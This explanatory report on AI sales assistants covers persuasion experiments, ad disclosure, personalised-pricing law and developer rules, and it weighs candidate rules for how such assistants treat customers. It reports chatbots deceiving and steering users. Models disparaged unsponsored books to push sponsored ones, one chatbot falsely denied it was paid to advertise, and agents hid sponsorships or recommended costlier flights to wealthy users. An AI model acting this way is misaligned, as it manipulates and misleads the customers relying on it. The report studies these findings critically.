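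Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were in fact sponsored. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero. Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time, so the search page had little or no effect. Moving to a chat made no significant difference either. The instruction to persuade did make a difference, and it worked about equally well with all five models.

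The warning and labels lowered the share who picked a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Disclosure may still have an effect, since after correction for the number of comparisons, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8. But even a 15-point fall would have left 46% of participants picking a sponsored book, far more than with neutral descriptions. This comparison is also weaker than the others because the labelled group took part in a separate study in February 2026, about three weeks after the unlabelled group.

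Participants could trade their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept it, with no significant differences, so people who had faced persuasion valued their choice about as much as the others did. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again. The share who kept the book fell from 37.6% to 32.4% in the group that had faced open persuasion without labels, and by almost the same amount, 5 points, in the group that had seen the warning and labels. If the second group had already understood what the chatbot was doing, the explanation should have changed fewer minds. However, the explanation described the experiment as a study of manipulation, which is stronger language than a shop would probably use on a label.

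Participants had little at stake. Almost two thirds preferred a dollar to a book that typically cost about $7, and people may be more careful with a $120 protection plan. Participants also had to choose a book, whereas a customer can turn down an optional product. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so on average they were no worse or more expensive than the rest. The experiment shows that a model can redirect people's choices, but it doesn't measure how much worse off this leaves them or whether a model would pressure some groups more than others.

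### Why the label did so little

The results suggest that many people saw the word "Sponsored" without connecting it to the chatbot's advice. Only 40% of the labelled group reported any promotion, despite an explicit warning, but those who did could usually name the promoted books. Salvi and colleagues think participants treated the label as a fact about the book and kept trusting the chatbot's descriptions.

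The models' methods made this mistake easier to make. They praised the sponsored books and disparaged the others. Caveats and discouraging remarks were 55 percentage points more common in descriptions of unsponsored books, and perfunctory descriptions were 42 points more common. Participants were most likely to pick a sponsored book when the model had used these two tactics. The models chose their own tactics, so this is a correlation, but it points to a weakness in labelling, because a label beside one book gives the customer no reason to doubt what the assistant wrote about the other four.

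The models used much the same tactics with and without labels, and occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. Instructing them to avoid being noticed made them more restrained and cut the share of participants who picked a sponsored book by about 20 percentage points. A seller that hides its aims may therefore give up some sales, but models given this instruction still did much better than neutral descriptions, and 85% of participants noticed nothing.

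### Asking the chatbot about its ads

In the book experiment, books that matched a request were randomly assigned to be sponsored or not, regardless of who the user was. By contrast, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that inferred each user's demographics, interests and personality from the conversation and worked a suitable product into its answers. The 179 participants saw no ads, unlabelled ads or ads with a small "Sponsored" link under the reply. The link opened a window that explained the ad and showed the user profile it was based on.

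About half of the people who had the link said they hadn't noticed it, and only three or four clicked on it. About 18 participants asked the chatbot about the advertising or told it to stop. One of them complained, "It LIED to me", because the chatbot had denied that anyone was paying it to advertise. Some people mistook the product links for references, which made the answers look better researched.

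The study had only about 30 people in each group and used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, which are now old models. It didn't measure purchases or compare demographic groups. Its most useful finding is that people who become suspicious of a chatbot are likely to ask the chatbot itself for an explanation. A false denial may therefore do more harm than a missing label. Models have also hidden sponsorships without being asked about them, as in the flight-booking tests.

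Tang and colleagues also found that users of the GPT-4o version rated it as more credible and helpful with unlabelled ads than with no ads, and gave it lower ratings when the ads were labelled. An operator that voluntarily discloses its sponsors may therefore look less trustworthy than a competitor that doesn't.

### What a price notice has to contain

Critics of personalised pricing call it "surveillance pricing". In January 2025, the FTC published early findings on the companies that help shops do this. Its staff examined documents from six firms, including Mastercard and McKinsey. Together the six had at least 250 clients, and their tools could respond to a shopper's location, abandoned baskets and mouse movements. To protect trade secrets, the agency gave only hypothetical examples. In one, a pharmacy leaves its regular customers out of a promotion because they are likely to buy anyway.

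The findings show what such tools can do, but not how often shops use them to charge people different prices. The FTC's chair at the time said retailers "frequently" set prices this way, but in August 2026 the agency wrote that the extent of the practice was not well understood. The FTC had voted 3–2 to release the findings. Ferguson (2025), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, accused the outgoing Democratic majority of rushing them out after a couple of months of gathering documents.

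Three sets of rules rely on telling the customer, and they differ in how much the seller has to reveal.

| Rule | What the customer must learn | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU consumer law | That the seller personalised the price through automated decision-making | In force since May 2022 |
| New York State's pricing law | That an algorithm set the price using the customer's personal data | In force since November 2025 |
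| FTC's proposed policy | That the price is personalised, on what basis, and from what types of data | Draft |

New York requires this sentence next to the price: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". The law took effect on November 10, 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Law Requiring Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Goes Into Effect* (2025). A federal judge had dismissed the National Retail Federation's claim that the compulsory notice violated retailers' freedom of speech, according to Law360's *National Retail Federation v. James* (2025). The retailers appealed, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, filed a brief defending the law in February (EPIC, 2026).

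The statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 349-A*, defines personal data as anything that someone could reasonably link to a particular customer or device. An assistant that creates discount codes for hesitant shoppers would probably also have to show the notice, because the law's only exception for discounts covers those offered to existing subscribers. The law exempts banks and anyone subject to the state's insurance law, so sellers don't have to show the notice for travel insurance, a common optional product. They may not have to show it for repair plans either, because New York regulates service contracts in its insurance law.

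Suppose one shopper sees the laptop protection plan at $140, another sees it at $100, and both see the disclosure New York requires. Neither can tell from it who was shown the higher price, and they couldn't tell from the EU notice either.

The *Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) describes personalised pricing without a clear explanation as likely to be unfair or deceptive where customers reasonably expect everyone to see the same price. Customers expect this on most shopping sites, but not when they apply for insurance or credit. Calling a price "specially selected" would not be a clear enough explanation. An adequate notice might explain that the shop estimated the customer's willingness to pay from earlier purchases on the same account.

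That notice would at least alert the shopper quoted $140 that the shop might be charging as much as it thinks she will pay. But she still wouldn't know that someone else can buy the same plan for $100. She most needs to know what other customers pay, and none of the three rules requires the seller to tell her.

The FTC's statement is a proposal and wouldn't bind anyone even in its final form, because the agency would still have to prove that a seller had broken an existing law. The commission approved it 2–0 and took comments until September 25, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Personalized Pricing Raises the Stakes for Ad Practices and Consumer Privacy*. *New York City's surveillance pricing ban bill and the FTC's draft policy* (2026) reports that it was still a draft in mid-November.

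### What an informed customer can do

According to the FTC, customers can respond to a personalised price by browsing privately, hiding their location, correcting wrong data, buying from a shop that charges everyone the same or deciding not to buy. The agency points out that American lenders already have to tell applicants when a credit report leads to worse terms, which lets applicants dispute errors.

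Telling the customer works best when the data is wrong or the customer can change it. A shopper who pays more because the shop has correctly worked out that she is 70 has nothing to correct. Private browsing also helps little in a chat, because customers reveal so much by describing what they need. A laptop protection plan usually comes up just as the customer is about to pay, when looking for another seller means starting again or leaving the laptop uncovered.

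The FTC's examples include customers with even less choice. A delivery company charges more to customers it believes can't leave home, a hotel raises its price for someone travelling to a funeral, and a taxi app charges extra for a ride to hospital because it detects a medical emergency. In the draft, the agency objects to these prices when the seller doesn't disclose them adequately. But a patient who learns about the surcharge still has to get to hospital. The agency declines to say whether some of these practices would be unfair even with full disclosure, so the patient's case remains open.

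Customers can protect themselves better against biased advice, because they can tell the assistant what they want. In the flight-booking tests, asking the assistant for a neutral table of every flight, and then for the cheapest acceptable one, almost eliminated recommendations of the sponsor's flight. A notice suggesting this request would be more useful than the word "Sponsored" alone. It would help less in a shop where the assistant offers only one protection plan, because the customer would have no other plans to compare.

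### Whether sellers change their behaviour

Disclosure can also help customers who never read the notice, if enough others read it and leave to make the practice unprofitable. The shop usually sells the laptop protection plan for $120, at a margin of $75. Suppose it finds 1,000 buyers who would pay $140 if they didn't know that others pay less. If all of them buy at $140, the margin per plan rises to $95 and total profit rises from $75,000 to $95,000.

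If the shop has to disclose the personalised price and one buyer in eight refuses to pay it, the other 875 still bring in $83,125, over $8,000 more than the shop would make without the surcharge. The surcharge remains worthwhile for the shop unless more than 21% of buyers walk away. The shop can also offer a price of $120 to anyone who complains. It then keeps most of the extra profit, and the surcharge falls on the people who didn't read the notice or didn't like to argue.

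Some sellers may drop personalised prices to avoid showing an alarming notice beside them. The FTC cites research in which people judged prices less fair when they depended on personal details. There is little evidence yet of how New York's sellers have responded. Proskauer's *Your Data, Your Price* suggests that the notice now appears in food-delivery apps, so at least some companies seem to have kept personalised prices and added it. If customers see the notice on every order, they may soon stop reading it.

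Customers wouldn't necessarily benefit if only some companies stopped personalising prices. In a study the FTC cites, the economists Andrew Rhodes and Jidong Zhou found that consumers can be worse off when only some companies in a market personalise prices than when all or none do.

New York's penalties are also weak at first. The attorney general must send a warning letter and give the seller time to comply before asking a court for an injunction or a fine of up to $1,000 per violation. A seller can therefore leave the notice out, wait for the letter and pay nothing under this law if it then complies.

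A notice can be useful even if very few customers read it. Journalists and regulators who see it know which sellers to investigate and can compare the prices that different people get. A regulator can also punish a seller for deception if it gives a false reason for a price, whereas a seller that says nothing is harder to challenge.

### Bans and the fate of discounts

Several American lawmakers have voted to ban surveillance pricing rather than rely on customers to protect themselves. Smalley (2026) reports in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* that Seattle banned the practice in October 2026 and that the New York City Council passed its own ban by 44 votes to 5 on November 12. The city's bill was awaiting the mayor's signature on November 14 and would take effect a year after becoming law. New York's state legislature passed a similar bill in June. Writing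 for the digital rights group EFF, Schwartz (2026) supported a California ban in *Yes to California's Bill to Ban Surveillance Pricing*.

EPIC has backed both disclosure and bans. It defended the state's disclosure law in court and testified for the city's ban, as described in its *New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing*. Grace Gedye of the advocacy group Consumer Reports, who worked on the city bill, told Smalley the ban would mean that "eight million fewer people will have to guess" whether their data affects the price. Unlike a notice, a ban protects people who don't see the label or can't shop elsewhere.

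Retailers reply that customers would lose discounts. The National Retail Federation told the court in New York that algorithmic pricing saves customers money. The battery example shows how this can be true, since a shop that had to charge everyone the same would keep the price at $60 and sell nothing to the group who would have bought at $30. It is less clear whether real customers gain overall. The FTC reads the limited research as showing that some gain and others lose, and that customers are less likely to benefit as the methods become more sophisticated.

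The New York City bill tries to preserve helpful discounts by exempting those that are genuine and transparent, including loyalty programmes and reduced prices for students and veterans. Under such an exemption, the battery shop could advertise a student price of $30. Students would know to ask for it, and everyone else could see that it existed. But the shop couldn't quietly offer $30 to anyone its assistant judged to be short of money. Some poor customers outside the recognised groups would lose a real saving, which is the strongest point in the retailers' favour.

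Sellers could also use the exemption to disguise surcharges as discounts. A shop could raise the plan's list price to $140 and give $20 off to everyone except the customers it expects to pay in full, which has the same effect as charging those customers a $20 surcharge. Enforcers will have to look at who gets the discount and why. A discount code that appears only when a shopper hesitates would be hard to defend as transparent. The city could fine a business up to $1,000 for each violation. If each surcharged sale counted as a violation and drew the maximum fine, a $20 surcharge would stop being profitable once the city caught more than one in 50.

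### Steering without a price change

All of these rules are about prices. In the other battery example, the assistant recommended the $60 "Pro" to one group and an identical $40 "Standard" to the other, and each box had the same price for everyone. New York's disclosure sentence, the EU's notice and the FTC's draft wouldn't apply, because the shop didn't use anyone's personal data to set a price. A city that bans different prices for the same product could argue that the two boxes contain the same product, but that argument would fail if the Pro had a slightly better feature.

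In their study, FTC staff described tools that steer shoppers by rearranging search results for different people, but noted that these tools weren't the study's intended focus. The 2026 draft doesn't cover them, although the general ban on deception still does. An operator could violate that ban if its assistant claims to recommend the best battery for the customer when it has chosen the most profitable one.

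European law goes a little further. It bans sellers from hiding that someone paid for a higher place in search results, and it requires sites that compare products from different sellers to explain the main factors behind their rankings. But a shop that favours its own most profitable product hasn't taken a payment from anyone, and a shop that sells only its own goods doesn't have to explain its rankings. It is also unclear whether a sentence in a chat counts as a search result.

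These rules apply even less to wording and persistence. The laptop shop that pitched its plan only to people over 65 charged everyone $120, so it could comply with every disclosure law and every ban on personalised prices without changing anything. If a law stopped it from charging older customers an extra $20, it could have the assistant ask them three more times instead.

A notice that covered this behaviour would have to describe the assistant's aims. It might state, for example, that the assistant earns the shop money from protection plans and mentions them more often to customers who seem likely to buy. No chatbot experiment covered here has tested such an explicit notice. It would probably have more effect than the word "Sponsored", but customers would still have to discount advice that the same assistant keeps giving them. Salvi and colleagues conclude that disclosure is necessary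 but far from sufficient, and suggest separating recommendations from commercial goals, having outsiders audit the assistant's instructions, or limiting the persuasive techniques it may use.

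## Candidate rules for the assistant, tested on hard cases

If a notice does little to protect customers, their protection depends more on the rules for what the assistant may offer, to whom and how insistently. Several rules sound reasonable, but they conflict even in ordinary sales.

### Whom the assistant serves

The operator pays for the assistant, and the customer relies on its answers. If a product suits the customer, both usually want the same thing. The choice of rule matters when the product doesn't suit the customer, or when nobody knows whether it does.

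*ChatGPT Can't Sell* (Tannenbaum, 2026) distinguishes an adviser that works for the buyer from a seller that works for the merchant. The adviser helps people compare options and leaves them free to buy nothing. The seller also moves a suitable buyer towards a purchase. General chatbots mostly behave like advisers. In 56 conversations where people told older OpenAI models they wanted to buy something, 24 of the first replies contained words of recommendation, but none contained a phrase like "add to cart" or "book a demo".

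Tannenbaum, whose company sells an AI sales agent, has a fairly strict standard for good selling. A reply should respect the buyer's firm limits, name the product that fits best (or no product, if none fits), answer the buyer's actual objection, be no longer than the buyer has time for, and propose only steps the assistant can carry out. He also ran a trial in which GPT-5-nano answered the same five shoppers twice, once as a general assistant and once as a sales representative. The sales representative proposed a concrete next step all five times, and the general assistant did so twice. Both clearly chose the right product only three times. Five shoppers are far too few to generalise from, but the trial illustrates how telling an assistant to sell can make it push for a next step more often without making it choose better products.

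### What developers let operators ask for

Most operators build their assistant on a model from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, whose published rules limit what the operator may ask for. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, ranks OpenAI's fixed rules above the operator's instructions, and the operator's instructions above the customer's. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) gives operators "broad latitude", reasoning that those who restrict their users too much will lose out to competitors. That reasoning is weaker for sales tactics, because customers can't switch to a competitor over a tactic they haven't noticed.

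In the 2025 edition's retail examples, a store can tell its assistant not to mention other stores. If a customer asks for a competitor's product, the assistant should decline and describe the store's own. A company can also forbid its assistant to give refunds and tell it to sound empathetic when it refuses. The assistant may admit that it can't give refunds but keep the empathy instruction secret.

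OpenAI doesn't allow anyone to use its models for manipulation. Its fairness rule, which operators can't override, also bars the models from showing preference based on demographic details when they help people make decisions, unless the law or the context requires it. Read literally, the fairness rule would stop the laptop shop from pitching its protection plan only to people over 65. But OpenAI's example is about giving the same mark to identical proofs by Mike and Maria, and a shop could argue that selling is a different context.

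That edition protects honesty less. By default, the model must not lie to customers or withhold facts that would materially change what they believe. An operator can override this default with an explicit instruction, although OpenAI warns that an operator who deceives people may break its usage policies and lose its account. If a shop told its assistant to hide a sponsorship, the model might therefore comply, and OpenAI might object later.

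Another of OpenAI's rules forbids the model to pursue "revenue or upsell for OpenAI or other large language model providers", but it doesn't cover sales for the operator. In OpenAI's example, a ChatGPT user who is short of money asks about upgrading, and a good answer compares the plans and points out that the free one may be enough. A shop's assistant could talk about warranties in the same way, but nothing requires the shop to make it do so.

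OpenAI has revised the Spec since then, most recently on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models now need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The new Spec is based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Operators still direct their applications within OpenAI's limits, and users direct the work within the operator's, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the absolute prohibitions unchanged, the ranking of instructions fundamentally the same, and the new Spec similar to the old one overall.

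The most relevant addition concerns personal information. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) explains that the model should not use a fact about someone merely because it is available. It should keep what a person told it separate from what it inferred, and answer fully and accurately if asked how it used personal context. An inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction of the same or higher rank. So when a rich traveller asks for the cheapest flight, the model should recommend it. Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed to do this in the steering experiment. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec.

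Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how its Claude models should think and behave. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character with OpenAI's emphasis on rules of action. The constitution compares the operator to an employer whom the model trusts a good deal but not unconditionally. Claude should follow an odd instruction if it plausibly has a legitimate business reason. Operators may limit what Claude does for customers but may not turn it against them. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should tell customers what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere, and should refuse to manipulate them against their interests, for example with false urgency. It should also refuse to take part in illegal discrimination or breaches of consumer law. Anthropic's separate usage policy forbids operators from using its models for fraudulent, abusive or predatory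 practices.

The two companies' rules have different weak points. Under Anthropic's, an assistant would not invent a deadline even if the shop demanded one. But Anthropic's discrimination rule covers illegal discrimination, and in most of the United States a shop may legally pitch a warranty only to older people. OpenAI's fairness rule isn't limited to illegal discrimination, but an explicit order could override its 2025 honesty rule. Neither company's rules specify how many times an assistant may mention a warranty.

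### What human sellers owe their customers

An ordinary shop worker must not mislead a customer but doesn't have to mention that the shop next door is cheaper. The worker may also praise the stock in vague terms and recommend whatever the manager wants to clear.

If a seller knows what the goods are for and that the buyer is relying on the seller's judgement to choose them, American commercial law normally adds an implied promise that the goods will be fit for that purpose. A customer who tells the assistant "I edit video, just tell me which laptop to buy" has arguably obtained that promise. The promise doesn't cover value, so a $1,000 laptop that edits video well would satisfy it even if a $700 one would have been good enough.

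Under the European Union's Insurance Distribution Directive of 2016, insurance sellers must ask questions to establish the customer's demands and needs before the sale, and any policy they propose must be consistent with them. The directive exempts many shops and travel companies that sell cheap insurance alongside something else, generally at up to €600 a year, but the insurer must still ensure that someone considers the customer's needs. An airline's assistant that adds travel insurance to a booking would often fall under this exemption.

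Since June 2020, Regulation Best Interest has required American stockbrokers who recommend an investment to an ordinary customer to act in that customer's best interest and not put the firm's interest first. Firms must also eliminate sales contests, quotas and bonuses tied to selling particular securities within a limited period, because these tempt brokers to recommend the wrong investments. An assistant that learns from completed sales always has a similar incentive.

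These stricter duties require sellers to learn about customers' traits. Regulation Best Interest lists the facts that make up a customer's investment profile, starting with age. An investment that locks money away for 15 years might suit a customer of 40 but be a terrible choice for one of 85, so a broker who ignored age to be fair would fail older customers. The broker uses age to judge whether the product suits the customer, not to predict whether the customer will buy it, as the laptop shop does.

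A laptop warranty involves much lower stakes than a pension, which is a fair reason for a lighter duty. But a warranty, like insurance, is hard for buyers to judge even after they have bought it. Ordinary retail law leaves much of the enforcement to disappointed customers, which works better for products like shoes, whose quality buyers can judge by using them.

### Six candidate rules

In the rules below, a trait is any lasting or personal fact about who the customer is, such as age, sex, race, wealth, occupation or pregnancy, whether or not the law protects it.

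1. Obedience: do whatever the operator lawfully asks.
2. Blindness: ignore the customer's traits, whether the customer stated them or the assistant inferred them.
3. Equal treatment: give every group the same offers at the same prices and with the same pressure.
4. Relevance: use a trait only when the customer has raised it and it bears on what the customer needs.
5. No sales goal: recommend only what the assistant would recommend if the operator had no sales goal.
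6. Open reasons: act only on reasons that the assistant could tell the customer.

If the assistant obeys all lawful instructions from operators, decisions stay with people who can be held accountable for them. Legislators decide what businesses may do, and operators know their products and customers. A model that overrides lawful instructions imposes its developer's morals on thousands of shops at once. But legislators wrote most of the relevant law with human sellers in mind. A salesperson who badgers elderly customers may tire of it or feel ashamed, and can reach only so many people, while an assistant can repeat the same tactic in a million chats. An obedient assistant would also behave differently in different places, because a pitch that is legal in Texas may need a justification in Britain.

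Blindness is easy to explain and protects customers from stereotypes. A woman who wants a lift kit for her truck gets the same advice as a man, and customers can mention their age without worrying that it will change the conversation. But the assistant can still treat groups differently by relying on proxies, as with the question about phone support. Followed strictly, the rule also makes the assistant obtuse, because it has to ignore a customer's pregnancy even after she mentions it.

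Equal treatment covers proxies for demographic traits because it compares what each group receives, not how the assistant decided. An outsider can check it by counting. But it conflicts with serving people according to need whenever groups' needs differ, and an operator can comply by treating everyone badly. If the assistant asks older shoppers to buy four times and everyone else once, asking everyone four times would satisfy the rule.

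The relevance rule lets the customer decide which traits count. It resembles the way people treat confidences, and it is close to the new guidance in OpenAI's Spec on stated and inferred facts. But customers don't always raise what matters, and someone who is embarrassed about money may not mention it. The rule also fails some customers who do. A customer who writes that money is extremely tight has raised a trait that bears on her need, so an assistant could use it to sell her the plan in monthly instalments. Jiang and colleagues found assistants doing much the same thing. To prevent this, the rule would have to let the assistant use the trait only to help the customer.

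The rule against recommending anything because of a sales goal addresses the source of the problem. An operator can still sell as much as it likes of a product that suits its customers, and loses only the sales that depended on bad advice. The rule may even increase profit. In an earlier version of the laptop example, 175 of every 1,000 shoppers needed the plan, and pitching only to older shoppers earned the shop $2,625. If the assistant can identify those 175 by asking a good question, pitches only to them, and half of them buy, the shop earns about $4,460, at a margin of $75 per plan and a cost of $12 per pitch. This approach earns more than the age-based policy as long as more than 36% of the people who need the plan buy it, ignoring any annoyance the question causes.

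An assistant without a sales goal isn't a neutral standard. The agents that Priyanshu and colleagues tested had no instruction to sell anything and still recommended more expensive flights to rich users. The rule is also ambiguous about unsolicited offers. An assistant without a sales goal might never mention a protection plan, so customers who would benefit from it wouldn't hear about it. A better version would allow the assistant to recommend a product only if an assistant without a sales goal would recommend it when that customer asked about it. The operator could then choose when the assistant brings the product up.

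The open-reasons rule has a long history in philosophy. Immanuel Kant proposed in 1795 that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle couldn't survive being made public. Anthropic uses a version of the idea in its constitution, treating influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has probably gone wrong. The rule allows commercial motives if the assistant is open about them. The assistant can say "We're promoting this brand this week," and the customer can discount the recommendation accordingly. Operators may dislike the rule because such disclosures could lower their revenue. Tannenbaum cites research by Farmer and Harding in which obvious signs of a profit motive could reduce what people would pay for products an AI recommended.

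The weakness of this rule is that a fluent model can nearly always find a respectable reason to give. If the assistant pitches a plan to a woman of 70 because older people often buy, it can tell her that many customers find the plan reassuring, which is true but isn't why it made the pitch. The rule therefore has to cover the assistant's actual reasons, meaning any fact that, if different, would have changed its behaviour. If the assistant would not have pitched to a shopper of 30 who typed the same words, then age was a reason, and the assistant must be able to say "I'm offering you this because people your age often accept", which few shops would want it to say.

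### The same six cases under every rule

Each case describes something an assistant might do, and the table shows whether each rule permits it.

- Laptop plan: the assistant pitches the plan only to shoppers over 65, because they accept more often.
- Car seat: a customer shopping for a pram mentions that she is due in March, and the assistant suggests a car seat.
- First-class upgrade: an airline's assistant offers a $600 upgrade only to travellers whose past spending suggests that they are wealthy.
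- Student discount: a shop advertises 10% off for students, and the assistant applies it when a customer mentions her course.
- Travel insurance: the assistant asks a traveller's age and quotes $90 at 75 for a policy that costs $30 at 35, because older travellers' claims cost more.
- "Just tell me what to buy": a $700 laptop would suit the customer perfectly well, but the assistant recommends one at $1,000 because the shop earns more on it.

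| Case | Obedience | Blindness | Equal treatment | Relevance | No sales goal | Open reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop plan | Yes, where legal | No | No | No | Only if it suits the shopper | No |
| Car seat | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| First-class upgrade | Yes | No | No | No | Probably | Depends on the reason |
| Student discount | Yes | No | No | No | Doesn't apply | Yes |
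| Travel insurance | Yes, where legal | No | No | No | Doesn't apply | Mostly |
| "Just tell me what to buy" | Yes, unless it misleads | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Blindness and equal treatment give the same answer here, but only blindness would permit a policy based on a proxy, such as pitching to everyone who asks about phone support.

The choice of cases affects how good each rule looks. Several involve using a trait in a way most people find harmless, which makes the two rules that object to nearly any use look worse. Adding the case of the Chicago car dealers who quoted black testers higher prices would make blindness look much better. Race hardly ever affects what someone needs from a shop, so an assistant that ignores it loses almost nothing. Age, pregnancy and income often do affect need, so a sensible operator might want blindness for race and a more flexible rule for the other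 traits.

### A customer who hasn't said that she is pregnant

The car seat is an easy case because the customer brought up her due date. A newborn needs a car seat to travel legally by car in the United States, so a helpful friend would mention it too.

Suppose she has said nothing, and the assistant infers the pregnancy from her purchases. The relevance rule forbids suggesting the car seat. The rule about sales goals permits it, since the car seat would be just as useful. The open reasons rule is harder to apply. The assistant could truthfully write "Your recent orders made me think you might be pregnant," but many people would be upset to read it, and some would have good reason to fear that a partner or parent might see it.

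This has happened without AI assistants. In 2012, the journalist Charles Duhigg reported that the American retailer Target was predicting pregnancies from purchases. Target found that some women disliked receiving pages of baby coupons, so it mixed the coupons with offers for things like lawn mowers to make the selection look random. The baby coupons might have been useful, but Target deliberately hid its reason for sending them, which the open-reasons rule forbids.

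KIberblick describes a related example from OpenAI's new Spec. A user once told the model that she was pregnant, and the model must not reveal this when it drafts a message to her colleagues. A detail that is fine in a private answer may be harmful if other people see it. A shop's assistant rarely knows who else can see the screen, which favours waiting until the customer raises the subject.

### The wealthy traveller and the student

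Telling a rich traveller about a first-class seat doesn't seem to wrong anyone badly, because the price is the same for everyone who asks and the offer is easy to refuse. But if only rich travellers are told, a traveller of modest means who has saved up for an anniversary trip might never hear about an upgrade they would have wanted. If the airline has empty seats and mentioning them takes little effort, it can tell everyone.

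Under open reasons, the verdict depends on why the assistant offers first class. Most travellers would accept "You've flown first class on your last three trips, so here's the price" as a reason, but not "Your purchases suggest you can afford it." Selecting people by past trips or by wealth would reach many of the same travellers, but only selecting by wealth would include a rich traveller who always flies economy. The assistant would then be disregarding the preference that traveller has shown because of their money.

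The student discount is a problem for the relevance rule. The customer mentioned her studies, but being a student doesn't change which laptop she needs, so the rule would require the assistant to withhold a discount that the shop advertises publicly. Treating a customer's means as relevant, along with her needs, would fix this, since students often have little money. But it would also let the assistant use other evidence of a customer's means, which brings back the problem of the customer who says that money is tight.

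Unlike a secret discount, this discount is visible to the customers who don't get it. The open reasons rule reflects that difference well, but the blindness and equal treatment rules don't reflect it at all.

### Why the older traveller pays more

Suppose the insurer pays an average of $20 in travel policy claims for a 35-year-old and $60 for a 75-year-old. It adds 50% for expenses and profit, which gives the prices of $30 and $90.

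Equal treatment requires a single price. If there are as many older travellers as younger ones, average claims are $40, and the same markup gives a price of $60. That saves each older traveller $30 at a younger one's expense, which some people would consider a fair way to share the risks of growing old. But younger travellers can go without a policy that costs three times their expected claims. If they all do, the price for older travellers returns to $90 and the younger ones have no cover. Sharing the cost works best when everyone has to buy, as in many public health systems, but travel insurance is usually optional.

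The assistant can openly defend most of the price difference between ages. "Your policy costs more because claims are higher at your age" explains $40 of the $60 gap. The other $20 comes from applying the same percentage markup to a larger sum. If the insurer's expenses are about the same for every customer, that $20 is extra profit from older travellers, and the assistant would need a different reason for it.

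British law allows insurers to use age if they assess the risk from relevant information they can reasonably rely on. Under a 2012 agreement between the industry and the government, an insurer that considers someone too old for its travel policy should direct them to a company that may cover them. An assistant could easily do the same, which would help the people a refusal harms most.

### A customer who hands over the choice

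Four of the rules share a weakness that appears when a customer says "just tell me what to buy." Obedience, blindness, equal treatment and relevance all allow the assistant to recommend the $1,000 laptop, because no trait is involved and every customer loses the same $300. Only the last two rules forbid it, because the assistant would choose the $700 laptop if it had no sales goal, and hardly anyone would take its advice if it gave the real reason, "because we earn more on this one."

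Under the obedience rule, the assistant may make the sale only if it doesn't mislead the customer, which is difficult here. She asked for a recommendation, and "This is the one for you" implies that the assistant chose it for her sake. The assistant could honestly reply, "This is the model we're promoting," but that wouldn't answer her request.

She is also the customer most like a broker's client, because she has stopped comparing and relies on the assistant completely. A long questionnaire would be unhelpful, since she has made it clear that she doesn't want one. The assistant would respect both her request and her interests by asking a single question about what she uses a laptop for, then making one recommendation and giving the main reason for it.

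The assistant can also go too far in the other direction and override the customer's choice. OpenAI's new Spec, as Mowshowitz quotes it, warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants puts its own judgement in place of theirs. The model can bring up something the person may have overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they will decide as a decision they have already made. If the customer replies that she wants the $1,000 laptop because it is prettier, the assistant should sell it to her.

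### Where the rules combine and where they conflict

Two rules do best on these cases. The rule about sales goals determines which products the assistant may recommend to someone, but it doesn't cover price. The open reasons rule also covers prices, timing and persistence, but applying it requires identifying the assistant's real reasons. Together, the rules would let the shop mention the laptop plan to anyone, explain what it covers and answer questions. The assistant would personally recommend the plan only to someone it suited, such as a customer who couldn't work without the laptop.

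The relevance rule can be used alongside them to protect privacy. It limits what information the assistant may use, whatever the purpose, and matters most for subjects such as pregnancy and illness, where a correct guess can do harm. Equal treatment is more useful as a way to find problems than as an instruction to the assistant. If older shoppers hear about the plan twice as often as others, the operator should find out why. More of them may have asked about spills, which is a reason the assistant could give to any of them.

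The assistant can still obey the operator on everything the other rules leave open. The operator chooses its stock, prices and tone, decides what to promote, and doesn't have to praise its competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic both arrange their rules roughly this way, putting the operator in charge within limits it can't remove.

The rules still conflict in some cases. Suppose the assistant guesses from a customer's hesitation that he is short of money, and it knows of a cheaper plan that would suit him just as well. An adviser with no sales goal would mention the cheaper plan. But the relevance rule forbids the assistant to act on the guess, and "You seem to be short of money" is an awkward reason to give. The shop can avoid the conflict by having the assistant mention the cheaper plan to everyone who asks about the expensive one, but then some customers who would happily have bought the expensive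 plan will choose the cheaper one.

Suitability also conflicts with equal treatment whenever groups differ in what they need, and rewording the rules doesn't resolve the conflict. An operator has to choose between the two, preferably before a regulator asks about the figures.

### The case for making the offer

A rule that only restrains selling can also harm customers, because people can't buy what they haven't heard of. The economist Lee Benham found in 1972 that eyeglasses cost more in American states that restricted advertising for them. When the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on advertising prescription drug prices in 1976, it observed that the lack of price information hurt the poor, the sick and the old most. They spent the most on drugs and were least able to compare prices between shops. An assistant that never mentioned optional products to older customers could do them the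 same kind of harm.

Leaving a group out of an offer can also be discrimination. In 2019, Facebook agreed to stop letting advertisers of housing, jobs and credit target people by age, sex or postcode, after civil rights groups complained that people were missing opportunities they never knew existed. A laptop plan matters far less than a job, but pitching only to older shoppers would still leave out 150 younger shoppers in every 1,000 who needed the plan. A 70-year-old who can easily refuse a warranty might also resent an assistant that withheld the offer to protect her.

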